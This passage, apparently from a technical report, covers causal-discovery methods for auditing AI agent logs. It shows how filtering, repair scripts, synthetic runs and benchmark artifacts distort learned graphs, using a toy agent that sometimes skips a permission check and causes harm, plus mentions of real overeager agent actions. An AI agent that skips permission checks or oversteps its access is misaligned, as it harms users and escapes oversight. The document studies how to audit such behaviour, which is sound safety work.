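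Milder filtering also does damage. Harm is rare in the toy audit, so an auditor might balance the table by keeping every harmful run and one in thirty of the others. About half of the remaining runs are then harmful. Long contexts and tool errors are independent in the agent but not in the balanced table, where tools fail in 32% of long-context runs and 28% of short-context runs. In runs with a short context and no tool error, the agent's apparent rate of skipped checks rises from 5% to 22%. With enough data, the PC algorithm would join L to E and lose the collider that let it direct the other arrows.

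*Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (Versteeg, Zhang and Mooij, 2022) points out that randomizing the suspected cause rules out confounding but not selection bias. An auditor who injects tool errors at random but then studies only the failed runs still has a selected sample.

### Repairing runs

The script could edit the runs with both behaviours instead of rejecting them. It might clear B, on the grounds that the credential is more serious, or clear A.

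| What the script does to runs with both | Neither | A only | B only | Both | P(A) | P(B) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them alone | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rejects them | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.50 |
| Clears B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.58 |
| Clears A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.58 |

For the third row, the covariance is 0 − 0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125, and dividing by the standard deviations (0.5 and 0.433) gives a correlation of −0.58. This is slightly stronger than under rejection, although the script discarded nothing.

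Repair works differently from filtering, because it adds an equation to the structural causal model. If the script clears B, the recorded value is

$$B' = B(1 - A),$$

and A → B′ is a genuine causal arrow in the process that made the data. Force A to 1 before the script runs and B′ is always 0. If the script clears A instead, the arrow runs the other way. The direction therefore depends on which field a programmer chose to edit, and neither arrow exists in the agent.

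A repair script can create an edge between two columns that it never changes. In the toy audit, the repair rule marked the check as skipped in every harmful run. Before the repair, harm depended on context length only through the skipped check. Afterwards, among runs marked as skipped, harm occurs in 23% of long-context runs and 28% of short-context runs. The rates differ because the harmful runs that the script relabeled make up about 10% of the short-context runs in this group but only 3% of the long-context ones. Conditioning on the other columns doesn't remove the difference, so PC keeps a direct edge between context length (L) and harm (H). An auditor could easily read that edge as evidence that long contexts make a skipped check less dangerous.

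A deterministic rule can also remove true edges from the learned graph by breaking faithfulness. For example, the toy audit could include a column R for the error flag in the run's summary, with a consistency rule that overwrites R so that it always equals E, the record of whether a tool call failed. Once E is known, R adds no information about skipped checks (S), as expected. But once R is known, E adds none either, which the graph E → S doesn't imply. PC finds both independencies and deletes the edges from R and E to S. If PC has only these three columns, it leaves S connected to nothing, although tool errors raise the rate of skipped checks in this agent from 8% to 29%.

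### What unlimited data would show

If their assumptions hold, PC, GES and FCI are guaranteed to converge on the correct equivalence class as the data grow. As with the CDC-MAS theorem, the correct class is the one for the whole process that produced the table, including the filter and repair script. If a language model wrote the trajectories from scratch, that process doesn't include the agent.

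Two hypothetical agents illustrate this limit. In the first, behaviours A and B are independent and each occurs in half of the runs. The second never does both, and its other three combinations are equally common. The script that rejects runs with both behaviours removes a quarter of the first agent's runs and none of the second's, and the resulting tables have the same distribution. No algorithm can tell from those tables whether the behaviours are independent or mutually exclusive, however many rows it gets. The number of rejected runs would distinguish the two agents, but the tables don't include it.

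More runs make the wrong answer look more certain. A common test for dependence between two yes/no variables multiplies the number of runs by the squared correlation, and the result is significant at the usual 5% level when it exceeds 3.84. With the rejection script, the expected result is about 25 for 100 runs, which is already enough to detect the false link, and about 25,000 for 100,000 runs.

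Mixing behaves a little differently if the real data are fixed, as they usually are. Take 52 real runs, the number of real overeager actions Anthropic had, and the rates of 10% and 90% from before. The test gives about 43 with 52 synthetic runs and 66 with 1,000. It then falls to 13 with 10,000 and 1.4 with 100,000, because λ(1−λ) shrinks once synthetic runs swamp the real ones. The false link has gone, but so in effect has the agent, which now accounts for one row in 1,900. Any relation that the generator puts between its own columns will by then decide the graph. (That the covariance depends on λ has a practical use, since it means an auditor can vary the synthetic share and watch which arrows change.)

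### When filtering and resampling do no harm

None of this makes every filter suspect. Let w(a, b) be the chance that a filter keeps a run with A = a and B = b. If the two are independent in the agent, the surviving runs have

$$P(a, b \mid K = 1) \propto P(a)\,P(b)\,w(a,b),$$

and this is a product of a term in a and a term in b exactly when w is. Two separate rules, one that looks only at A and one that looks only at B, therefore leave A and B independent. The rule against having both isn't of this form, and nor is "keep the failures".

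It also matters whether the filter acts on causes or on effects. *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) relies on the principle that the distribution of an effect given its direct causes stays the same when only the root causes (variables with no causes in the graph) change in frequency. Its method downsamples a dataset to vary the root causes, then looks for a set of candidate parents given which a variable's distribution does not change. In the toy audit, long contexts and tool errors are the root causes, so an auditor could double the share of long contexts without changing the skip rate in any of the four combinations of context length and tool error. The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes, so unrecorded task difficulty could make those skip rates change. The principle also doesn't cover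 adding extra failures, which auditors usually want, because failures are effects.

A careful design can keep one quantity safe while distorting others. Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation*, start from randomized trials and discard some of the participants on purpose, so that treatment comes to depend on background characteristics. The aim is a confounded dataset with a known true effect, for testing statistical methods. They prove that an earlier procedure could leave the effect unrecoverable even from infinite samples, because it changed the mix of backgrounds as well. Their own version keeps a participant who has treatment T and background C with probability

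$$\frac{1}{M} \cdot \frac{P^*(T \mid C)}{P(T)},$$

where P* is the dependence they want to create and M is a constant large enough to keep the ratio below 1. Averaged over treatments, the chance of survival is 1/M for every background, so the mix of backgrounds doesn't change. How the outcome responds to treatment and background doesn't change either, and the usual adjustment for C recovers the average effect. An algorithm that learned a graph from the same data would still draw an edge between C and T, and that edge would be a generator artifact. The sampling is harmless for estimating an effect and harmful for learning the graph.

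### What better methods can restore

In the example, recording the source of each run in a column D undoes the damage from mixing sources. A and B are independent given D, so PC deletes the edge between them. The arrows out of D then show which columns the generator gets wrong. But adding D can't correct a false relation that the generator builds into its own runs.

Filtering is harder to undo. Armen and Evans consider PC inappropriate for selected data, and the earlier corrections they review require knowing how the data were selected. This is hard to know in medicine but easier in an audit, where the filter may be a script that the auditor can read and rerun. It remains hard for sets like the 52 overeager actions, which depend on what a person happened to notice.

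If the filter is unknown, independence patterns among a few variables can show only so much about causation. One popular rule uses X, Y and a switch that nothing else in the system affects. For an agent, the switch could be an injected fault. Under this rule, X causes Y if the switch and Y are dependent but become independent given X. Versteeg and colleagues enumerated the possible graphs by computer and found that under selection bias, neither this rule nor any other based on independence among three variables is valid.

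With four variables there is a sound pattern, the Y-structure, in which two independent causes both affect a third variable, which affects a fourth. The toy audit's graph has this shape, since long contexts (L) and tool errors (E) both affect whether the agent skips the check (S), which affects harm (H). A filter that depended on S or H would make L and E dependent, as balancing the table did. So if L and E are still independent in the filtered data, and the rest of the pattern holds, S → H is a real effect with no hidden common cause. "Real" here means real in the whole process that produced the data, including the simulator. The balanced table lacks this pattern, so the method draws no conclusion from it rather than a wrong one.

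FCI allows for both hidden causes and selection. Dai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) note in *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* that it already extracts everything independence tests alone can provide. In *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, Chen and Mooij (2026) give the first complete method for identifying effects from FCI's output when selection is present. Their algorithm either returns a formula for the effect or fails. If it fails on a graph learned from purely observational data, no method can identify the effect from that graph. They also show that an arrowhead pointing at a variable means that the variable did not influence selection, which is useful to an auditor who suspects that a particular column did.

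However, this algorithm identifies effects among selected runs, which can be misleading. In the earlier example, the script rejects runs with both behaviours. If A is forced to 1, B never occurs in the surviving runs, but if A is forced to 0, B occurs in half of them. By this definition A has a large effect on B, although changing A never changes B in any run. Chen and Mooij give conditions for recovering the effect in the unselected population, but these require further assumptions about how the selection works, which the filtered data can't fully confirm.

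Other methods assume more about the form of the equations and get more in return. Qiu, Montagna and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Under Hard Selection Bias*, start from the fact that a filter with a sharp boundary only rescales the density of the data inside the boundary:

$$\log p(x \mid K = 1) = \log p(x) - \log P(K = 1).$$

The last term is constant, so the gradient of the log density is the same before and after filtering. From that gradient, Qiu and colleagues can recover the complete graph when each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, unless the functions are all linear and the noise Gaussian. In simulations with five variables, a filter that kept a tenth of the data lowered their method's F1 score on arrows from 0.90 to 0.76, and that of DirectLiNGAM, a standard method, from 0.99 to 0.64. With ten variables, the filtered scores were nearly equal,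 at 0.59 and 0.56. The yes/no flags in the toy audit have no gradient, so the method could apply only to measurements such as context length or response time. The theory doesn't cover filters that involve chance, such as a person who sometimes notices a problem, and Qiu and colleagues report that the gradient is hard to estimate when the filter removes much of the data.

Dai and colleagues look for traces of selection in the covariances of linear Gaussian systems. Under their assumptions, these traces suffice to identify a classical model with hidden factors. In one of their examples, however, a filter selects samples by a weighted sum of four independent variables. The resulting covariances satisfy the same three constraints as those of four variables with a single hidden common cause, so an auditor could not tell from these constraints alone whether a hidden cause or a filter had produced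 them.

An auditor who runs experiments still has to track when the data were filtered. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) describes a trial that enrols only people whose blood glucose and hearing scores have a high sum, though the two are unrelated in the population. The treatment then lowers glucose, which leaves hearing unchanged but alters the relation between the two. Standard methods for interventional data would give the false result that hearing affects glucose. The paper's algorithm avoids this error by modelling each participant both before and after the treatment, and it recovers the causes and the selection up to an equivalence class. An auditor who picks out failed runs and re-runs them with a change is also selecting before intervening.

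All of these methods assume that the surviving rows are unchanged from what the system produced. A repair script breaks that assumption, and the simplest remedy is to keep the original value of B in its own column beside the edited one. The original is still independent of A, so the arrow from A leads only to the edited column.

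## Experiments on simulated benchmarks

To measure how often an algorithm draws the right arrows, researchers need data whose true causal graph they know. They rarely know the true graph of a real system, so they usually simulate data. They draw a random graph, give each arrow a random strength, generate a table of data from it, and compare the algorithm's graph with the original. Several algorithms scored very well on such tests, partly because the simulations added unintended regularities to the data. These experiments come from general causal discovery and none used agent trajectories, so applying their results to agents is an inference.

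### How units can decide the direction of an arrow

NOTEARS looks for the loop-free graph with the smallest squared prediction error, and two variables are enough to show what can go wrong. Let A have variance 1, and let B = A + N, where the noise N also has variance 1 and is independent of A. The true graph is A → B. A variable without parents contributes its whole variance to the error, while a variable with a parent contributes only the part that the parent can't predict. This gives

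$$\mathrm{MSE}(A \to B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B \mid A) = 1 + 1 = 2,$$

$$\mathrm{MSE}(B \to A) = \mathrm{Var}(B) + \mathrm{Var}(A \mid B) = 2 + 0.5 = 2.5.$$

The correct graph has the smaller error. If someone records A in a unit a tenth as large, every value of A is multiplied by 10 and its variance by 100. The errors become 100 + 1 = 101 for A → B and 2 + 50 = 52 for B → A. The method now chooses B → A, although only the unit of A has changed.

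The general rule is simple. If r is the correlation between A and B, then

$$\mathrm{MSE}(A \to B) - \mathrm{MSE}(B \to A) = r^2\,(\mathrm{Var}(A) - \mathrm{Var}(B)),$$

so the better-scoring arrow always runs from the variable with the smaller variance to the one with the larger. If both variables are standardized, meaning rescaled to variance 1, the two errors tie at 1.5.

### Varsortability

Reisach and colleagues introduced varsortability to measure how closely the order of the variances matches the causal order. It is the share of directed paths that end at a variable with a higher variance than the one they start from:

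$$v = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(i,j,k) \in P} \mathrm{inc}(V_i, V_j)$$

Here $V_i$ is the variance of variable i. The set P contains a triple (i, j, k) whenever a directed path of k arrows leads from i to j, and |P| is the number of triples. The function inc equals 1 if the first variance is smaller, ½ if the two are equal, and 0 if the first is larger. In a chain A → B → C with variances 1, 3 and 2, variance rises along the paths from A to B and from A to C but falls from B to C, so v = 2/3. Sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order when v = 1 and the reverse of one when v = 0.

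The usual simulations push v towards 1. They often draw the strength w of each arrow at random, with |w| between 0.5 and 2 and either sign. The cause contributes w² times its variance to the effect, and noise adds more, so variance rises along any arrow with |w| > 1 unless another path cancels part of the influence. |w| exceeds 1 in two thirds of the draws. The added noise often makes variance rise along weaker arrows too, and for an arrow out of a variable with no parents, the probability of a rise is above 0.93.

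Reisach and colleagues tested how much this matters on random graphs with 10, 30 and 50 variables, drawing 1,000 samples from each model. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in every setting. They then wrote a deliberately naive baseline, sort-and-regress, which sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on all those before it, with a penalty that removes weak arrows. It matched both NOTEARS and GOLEM, a related algorithm that maximizes a likelihood.

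After standardization, the baseline did no better than the same regression with a random order. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances also became far less accurate. Both could be expected to miss some arrow directions, since Gaussian data with unequal noise variances identify only an equivalence class of graphs, but on standardized data they failed to recover the class as well. The version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise variances improved. On raw data, its first optimization steps tend to favour arrows that run against the causal direction. Algorithms such as PC and GES don't use the scale of the data in this way, so this particular shortcut did not help them.

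Varsortability was lower in the real data that Reisach and colleagues tested, a well-known dataset from Sachs and others with 853 measurements of 11 proteins and a consensus graph of how the proteins affect one another. It was 0.57, and most algorithms performed about as well as a random order or an empty graph. A later paper by a team with some of the same members reported 0.65 on its own resamples of the data. Both values are in the range, roughly 0.33 to 0.66, where sorting by variance gave no significant advantage over a random order in simulations with ten variables. One dataset can't show what is typical of real systems, and a consensus graph may contain errors, but these results do show that it isn't safe to assume a varsortability of 0.94 for real data.

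### Patterns that survive rescaling

Many later benchmarks standardized their data. This removes the differences in variance but doesn't change the correlations, which also contain patterns created by the simulation. For example, in a chain of four variables where every arrow has strength 1 and every noise term has variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. The correlations rise along the chain, even after standardization, because each variable inherits more variance than the one before it while the added noise stays the same.

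Reisach and colleagues turned this into a rule for standardized chains, which chooses the direction in which the correlations tend to grow. With arrow strengths between 0.5 and 2, the rule was right for 73% of three-variable chains and 97% of ten-variable chains. A chain and its reverse are Markov equivalent, so independence tests could do no better than chance. The rule did better because every arrow strength came from the same distribution, as did every noise level. With strengths between 0.1 and 0.9, its accuracy on ten-variable chains fell to 56%.

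Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, extended the idea from chains to graphs in general. For each variable they compute the share of its variance that all the other variables together can predict:

$$R^2_t = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X_t - E[X_t \mid \text{all other variables}])}{\mathrm{Var}(X_t)}.$$

Rescaling a variable multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so R² doesn't change. R²-sortability has the same formula as varsortability, with R² in place of variance. In the four-variable chain above, the R² values are 0.50, 0.75, 0.83 and 0.75. The last value is lower than the third because the last variable has no effects in the chain that could help predict it. Of the six paths, R² rises along four, stays the same along one and falls along one, which gives an R²-sortability of 0.75.

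The 2023 paper proves that R² at the end of a chain approaches 1 as the chain gets longer, provided the logarithm of the arrow strengths is positive on average. Variance grows so much along such a chain that standardizing the data shrinks the noise in late variables almost to nothing, and each late variable becomes nearly a fixed function of its causes. Few real systems behave like that, so standardized benchmarks can be unrealistic in a new way.

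The team tested a version of sort-and-regress that sorts by R² on 1,000 standardized models, each with 20 variables and about 40 arrows. When R²-sortability was close to 1, this baseline beat PC and matched or beat a fast version of GES. On scale-free graphs, where a few variables have very many connections, it beat both algorithms at all but the lowest values of R²-sortability. The protein data have an R²-sortability of 0.82, which is high but below the level at which the baseline won in simulation. On these data, sorting by R² gave wrong predictions about interventions for an average of 48 of the 110 ordered pairs of proteins, compared with 44 for PC and 53 for a random order.

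### Sorting by relatives

Both patterns depend on the numbers attached to the arrows. In *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found a third pattern in how the arrows are arranged. They call two variables relatives if they share an ancestor, and they count every variable as an ancestor of itself. If x is an ancestor of y, then every ancestor of x is also an ancestor of y, so every relative of x is also a relative of y. The number of relatives therefore never falls along an arrow in any loop-free graph.

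In the toy audit, long context (L) has three relatives: itself, the skipped check (S) and harm (H). Tool error (E) also has three. S and H have four each, because L and E are both upstream of them. The count rises along L → S and E → S and stays the same along S → H. Scoring a rise as 1 and a tie as ½ gives a rel-sortability of 2.5/3, or 0.83. An analyst can estimate these counts without knowing the graph, because under faithfulness a variable's relatives are exactly the variables it correlates with.

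The theorem permits ties, and a tie gives no information about direction. The count rises from x to y only if y traces back to some root cause that x does not. This explains why the density of the graph matters. In a very sparse graph, few variables have more than one root cause, and in a very dense one nearly all variables trace back to the same roots. For large random graphs with about c arrows per variable, the paper proves a lower bound on the expected score of an arrow from x to y:

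$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left(1 - \exp\left(e^{-2cq_y} - e^{-2cq_x}\right)\right),$$

where $q_x$ and $q_y$ are the positions of x and y in the causal order, from 0 to 1. For an arrow from a variable a tenth of the way along to one halfway along, the bound is 0.54 at c = 0.1, 0.71 at c = 2 and 0.56 at c = 10. In simulations with up to 100 variables, rel-sortability was high from c = 1 to about c = 5. The paper lists the settings of 26 earlier studies, and all of them used between 0.75 and 4 arrows per variable.

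By then other researchers had proposed ways of generating data that would remove the earlier patterns. One, internal standardization, standardizes each variable while generating the data rather than afterwards. Two others, DaO and UUMC, choose the effect strengths and noise levels to suit each graph. All three keep varsortability near 0.5, as ordinary standardization does. They change the equations but not the graph, so none removes the pattern in relatives. With one or two arrows per variable, sorting by relatives came close to the best algorithm in the comparison on both ordinary and internally standardized data. On DaO and UUMC data, it matched or beat sorting by R² for moderately sparse graphs.

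This pattern may make even algorithms that ignore the scale of the data look better than they are. The paper proves that if the number of relatives rises along every arrow, the graph is the only member of its Markov equivalence class, so independence tests can in principle direct every arrow. Most simulated graphs don't meet this condition, but their equivalence classes are still small. In random graphs with 30 variables, conditional independence leaves 28% of the arrows without a direction when there is one arrow per variable, 9% when there are two and 3% when there are four. An algorithm like PC can therefore look good at finding directions because the benchmark contains few hard cases.

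Graphs from applied work vary a lot more. Eleven of them, taken from a standard collection and a model of a factory, had rel-sortabilities from 0.50 for the protein network to 0.96 for the full production line. The *alarm* network, which is for monitoring hospital patients, scored 0.86. A benchmark with values only near the top of that range is a poor guide to systems near the bottom.

### What better benchmarks can establish

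The simplest remedies are to report these measures for every simulated dataset and to include the naive baselines in every comparison. If an algorithm can't beat sort-and-regress, the comparison gives no evidence that it found anything beyond the shortcut. It also helps to vary the arrow strengths and the density, or to generate graphs differently. Reisach and colleagues suggest generating a graph that may contain loops and copying it over successive time steps, with arrows only from each step to the next. If every influence eventually feeds back to its source, rel-sortability tends to 0.5 as the number of steps grows. In their test with ten variables, rel-sortability averaged 0.88 with 5 steps and 0.53 with 50.

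After questions from reviewers, Ferdous and Gani (2026), in *Composable Causality*, applied such a check to their own benchmark of simulated time series, which uses nine graphs with four to eight variables. Varsortability averaged 0.93 among variables measured at the same moment. On the raw data, DYNOTEARS, a version of NOTEARS for time series, had an F1 score of 0.99, and sort-and-regress had 0.93. After standardization, these scores fell to 0.82 and 0.81, and a random order scored 0.79. The lead of DYNOTEARS over its best competitor shrank from 0.23 to 0.05.

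The drop was limited because time already fixes the direction of most arrows in these graphs, and only one to three arrows per graph join variables from the same moment. Algorithms that don't depend on scale showed no drop. Even the standardized scores are somewhat optimistic, because Ferdous and Gani tuned the algorithms against the true graph on a separate series, which nobody could do with a real system. They describe synthetic results as "diagnostic rather than confirmatory" and expect that other artifacts remain in their generator.

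A benchmark can also use several unrelated generators. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,000 conventional random models with 100 models of operational processes that people can inspect and 100 built from scientific formulas. It also includes public real-world tables with published graphs. Algorithm rankings changed substantially from one family to another, and no method was best on all of them. An auditor has little reason to expect an algorithm that wins only on random graphs to win on agent logs.

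*CausalArena* also covers a newer risk, which comes from some recent tools that are neural networks trained in advance on large collections of simulated datasets. Such a tool may score well because the test data resemble its training data, and any fixed public benchmark can end up in the training data of later tools. Li and colleagues therefore initially released only half of each family and kept the rest for later evaluation. A pretrained tool also effectively adds a second generator to an audit. Even if every trajectory is real, the tool may fill gaps in the evidence with arrows that were common in its training simulations.

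*CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot et al., 2025) asks researchers to state in advance which causal models, questions and data they want a method to handle. Its software then draws random test cases from this "Space of Interest". The paper proves that, with sufficiently flexible mechanisms for discrete variables, every dataset in the space has some chance of appearing. Some datasets may still be extremely unlikely, so passing a few hundred test cases doesn't rule out rare failures.

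An auditor could define a space that resembles the toy audit, with yes/no variables, a rare outcome and a hidden variable for task difficulty. The auditor could then measure how often PC recovers S → H when only 33 runs in a thousand are harmful. If PC usually fails in these simulations, the auditor would know not to trust it on the real log. Success would be weaker evidence, because the real agent might not resemble anything in the space. Panayiotou and colleagues present the software as a complement to studies of real data, not as a benchmark for direct deployment.

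### When the pattern is real

Such a regularity is not always a flaw, because variation does accumulate in some systems. In a factory, a small deviation at one station can carry over to the next and combine with new ones there. If an engineer has good reason to think that variance grows along the line and that the units are comparable, ignoring that pattern would waste information. Reisach and colleagues say in the 2021 paper that if variances carry information about the causal order, an algorithm should use it.

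Every method that goes beyond a Markov equivalence class without experiments relies on some asymmetry between cause and effect. *Causal Discovery via Quantile Partial Effect* (Chen, Sun and Du, 2025) uses the shape of the distribution, measured by how each quantile of one variable shifts as the other changes. Under the paper's assumptions, if the shifts fit a known family of functions in only one direction, that direction is the causal one. This result also depends on an assumption about the data, but the paper states it openly, so users can dispute it, whereas users relied on varsortability for years without noticing.

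Comparable units aren't enough to justify sorting variables by variance. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both distances are in centimetres, yet the effect may vary much less than the cause. Variance also can't keep growing in most real systems, because later variables would soon take impossible values. An auditor who wants to sort by variance therefore needs evidence from the system itself, such as an experiment in which changing an early variable increases the spread of a later one.

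### Units, counts and flags in agent logs

Agent logs contain many running totals, such as tokens, tool calls, retries and errors. Suppose each step of a run has an independent 10% chance of a tool error. The variance of the error count then grows by 0.09 per step, reaching 0.9 after 10 steps and 3.6 after 40. Sorting these counts by variance would put them in time order, but the log already records that order.

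The danger arises when variables measure different quantities. Suppose context length has a standard deviation of 20,000 tokens across runs, and the number of tool errors has a standard deviation of 1.5. The variances are 400 million and 2.25, so a method based on squared error will draw the arrow from errors to context length. If the auditor measures context length in units of 100,000 tokens instead, its variance is 0.04 and the arrow reverses. A simulator can have the same effect even if the units stay the same. For example, if it stops every run after 20 steps, context lengths vary less than they do in deployment, and a learned arrow may point in different directions in simulated and real runs.

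Yes/no flags have no units, but their variance still depends on how common they are. A flag that is "yes" in a share p of runs has variance p(1 − p), which is small for rare events and largest at p = 0.5. In the toy audit, the effects are rarer than their causes, so variance falls along every path and varsortability is 0. A squared-error method that compared only S and H would choose H → S (harm makes the agent skip its checks), because that direction has an error of 0.126, against 0.135 for the true direction.

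Increasing the share of failures changes this. The table shows the variances of the four flags in the toy audit when the auditor discards harmless runs at random until harmful runs make up a chosen share of the remaining runs.

| Share of harmful runs | L | E | S | H | Varsortability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (the agent's own rate) | 0.210 | 0.160 | 0.107 | 0.032 | 0 |
| 51% (one harmless run in thirty kept) | 0.236 | 0.208 | 0.244 | 0.250 | 1 |
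| 90% | 0.248 | 0.234 | 0.220 | 0.090 | 0 |

At 51%, sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and at 90% the order is exactly reversed again. The agent is the same in all three rows. An auditor who happened to balance the table could get the right directions from a squared-error method because of the sampling rate, and wrongly conclude that the method works on agent logs.

Sorting variables by their number of relatives would be an unreliable substitute. In the balanced table, L and E are correlated with each other as well as with S and H, so all four variables have the same number of relatives and sorting cannot order them. Step-level graphs may have the same problem. If an agent rereads everything before each action and the task description is the only root cause, every step has the same relatives. If each step also depends directly on all earlier ones, there are no conditional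 independencies, and PC could not orient any arrows from the data alone. The usual benchmarks have small equivalence classes, so they would greatly overstate how much of such an agent's causal graph can be learned.

The order of the steps helps much more in determining causal direction. An error at step 12 cannot have caused a skipped check at step 5, whatever the variances are. In the experiments by Ferdous and Gani, the random-order baseline reached 0.79 largely because it used information about which measurements came first. An auditor who keeps one variable per step, or per stage of the run, gets these directions without any assumption about scale, but still needs the data to determine which arrows exist. Run-level flags like those in the toy audit don't record the order of the steps, so the algorithm has to infer direction from any asymmetry left in the table.

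## Tests of generated, filtered and repaired records

A researcher who builds a benchmark writes the equations that produce the data, whereas a generative model has to learn them from examples. An auditor who uses such a model to add failures therefore needs to know whether the generated records keep the causal structure of the examples. Most experiments on this question use medical or simulated tables, so applying their results to agent logs is an inference. The exceptions are the experiments on agent datasets at the end of this section.

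### Independencies in generated tables

In *CasualSynth*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested several generators on *alarm*, a hospital-monitoring network with 37 variables. For each conditional independence that the true graph implies, they ran a test at the 5% level on 10,000 generated records. The violation rate is the share of these independencies that the test rejects. A perfect generator would score about 0.05, because the test rejects that share of true independencies by chance.

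GReaT, a language model fine-tuned to write table rows as text, scored 0.182. TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables, scored 0.215, and two older kinds of neural generator scored 0.380 and 0.420. Yet GReaT and TabDDPM matched single columns well, with no significant difference from the real ones.

The two findings are compatible because a column's distribution contains no information about how that column relates to others. If A and B each occur in half of all runs, they can occur together in anywhere from 0% to 50% of runs, and they are independent only at 25%. There is no particular reason for a model that approximates the joint distribution to produce exactly that value. Cheng and colleagues add that such models also inherit chance correlations from their training sample.

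The violation rate counts broken independencies but doesn't measure how strong the resulting dependencies are. With 10,000 records, a correlation of 0.02 is significant in an ordinary test (10,000 × 0.02² = 4, just above the threshold of 3.84), so some of these violations may be tiny. Even tiny violations could leave false edges in a graph learned with PC. The rate also doesn't count missing dependencies. On a smaller graph, a baseline that drew every column independently had a violation rate of 0.000, although its records contained no causal structure.

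The paper's own method samples each record from a known causal model, then has a language model write it up as text, such as a clinical note. Its violation rate on *alarm* was 0.050, but this was measured before the language model wrote up the records, so it only confirms that the sampled records match the causal model they came from.

The writing stage more closely resembles a language model generating a trajectory. A checking program reads the values from the text, and if they don't match the record, the model tries again, up to ten times. The method logs records that never pass and leaves them out of the dataset. On the first attempt, Llama-3.1-70B wrote 82% of typical records correctly but only 18% of atypical ones. Ten attempts raised these figures to 99% and 88%. A smaller model, Llama-3-8B, reached only 58% on atypical records.

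The check is therefore a filter, and Cheng and colleagues show that it weights each record by its chance of passing. In the toy audit, the agent does harm in 1% of runs where it makes the permission check. Suppose a language model treats these harmful runs as atypical and harmless runs with a permission check as typical. At the first-attempt rates, the filter would reduce the 1% to 0.2%, and the permission check would look far more protective than it is. After ten attempts, the figure would be 0.9%.

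### When the effect comes before its causes

TabPFN is a neural network trained on about 130 million simulated datasets. It generates a table one column at a time, in the order the columns are listed. *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure* (Tugnoli, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the column for an effect comes before the columns for its causes.

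The researchers tested TabPFN on the graph X₀ → X₁ ← X₂ ← X₃, in which X₀ and X₂ are independent. If TabPFN generates X₁ first, it must then draw X₀ and X₂ conditional on X₁, which makes them dependent. With perfect conditional distributions, these dependencies would cancel out in the finished table. With distributions estimated from 20 records, they did not, and the correlation between X₀ and X₂ averaged −0.15. With 500 records, it averaged −0.03. When the researchers made TabPFN draw each variable given only its direct causes, the correlation was close to zero at both sizes.

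Across their datasets, most independencies nevertheless survived ordinary generation. The researchers listed the independencies that a test did not reject in the real records, then ran the same tests on the generated ones. The median share that survived ranged from 75% to 100%, and conditioning on direct causes made little difference. This measure is fairly lenient because a test on 20 real records misses many true dependencies, so some of the listed independencies are false.

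Results were less uniform on intervention data, where TabPFN received a table in which half the records had the treatment set to one value and half to another. On the four-variable graph, conditioning on direct causes preserved significantly more independencies at four of six sample sizes, and at five of six in a noisier version. On most of the public datasets, both methods preserved nearly all independencies. The evidence that causal conditioning preserves more independencies under intervention therefore comes mainly from one small graph that the researchers designed to expose the problem.

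Estimates of effects improved more broadly, though not always enough to be useful. With 20 records from the four-variable graph, the median error fell from 1.23 to 0.19, against a true effect of 4.98. On data from a diabetes simulator, where the causal graph was only partly known, putting causes before effects reduced the error from 84.9 to 50.7. The true effect was 2.29, so even the improved estimates were too inaccurate to be useful. With 1,000 records, the error was still 28.1.

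Someone who asks a language model for "a run in which the agent skips its permission check" also fixes the effect first. The model then has to fill in the circumstances, and its output may tend toward those that make the best story. Suppose the generated runs match the toy agent's rate of skipped checks, and the runs without a skipped check are accurate in every respect, but every run with a skipped check has both a long context and a tool error. Tool errors would then occur in 43% of long-context runs and 17% of short-context ones, although tool errors and context length are independent in the agent. PC would therefore put an edge between them. There appears to be no published test of this on trajectories. An auditor could reduce the risk by sampling the circumstances first, at known rates, and letting the agent or the model continue from there.

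### Good predictions, wrong effects

Developers often judge synthetic data by training a predictor on them and testing it on real data. Xu (2026), in *Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference*, shows that data can pass this test and still give inaccurate estimates of a treatment effect, the average change in an outcome caused by a treatment. In one simulation, the true effect was 0.418. Predictors trained on records from a language model performed well, but two standard estimators applied to those records gave 0.475 and 0.510.

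The reason lies in what prediction rewards. Let π(W) be the chance of treatment given background variables W. Xu splits a model's avoidable squared error in predicting the outcome into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = E\big[\Delta_m(W)^2\big] + E\big[\pi(W)\{1-\pi(W)\}\,\Delta_\tau(W)^2\big].$$

The first part contains the error in the average outcome, Δm, and the second part contains the error in the treatment effect, Δτ. The weight on the second part is at most ¼ and approaches zero when nearly every record has the same treatment.

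In the toy audit, the "treatment" is skipping the check, which happens in 12.2% of runs, so the weight is 0.122 × 0.878 = 0.107. Skipping raises the rate of harm from 1% to 20%. A generator that produces harm in 2.2% of runs with a check and 11.2% of runs without one matches the overall rate of harm but halves the effect of skipping. Its squared prediction error is still only about 4% higher than the best possible, so a developer who looked only at prediction would probably accept it. With few real runs, the weakened effect can also fall below the threshold of an independence test, and the arrow then disappears from the learned graph.

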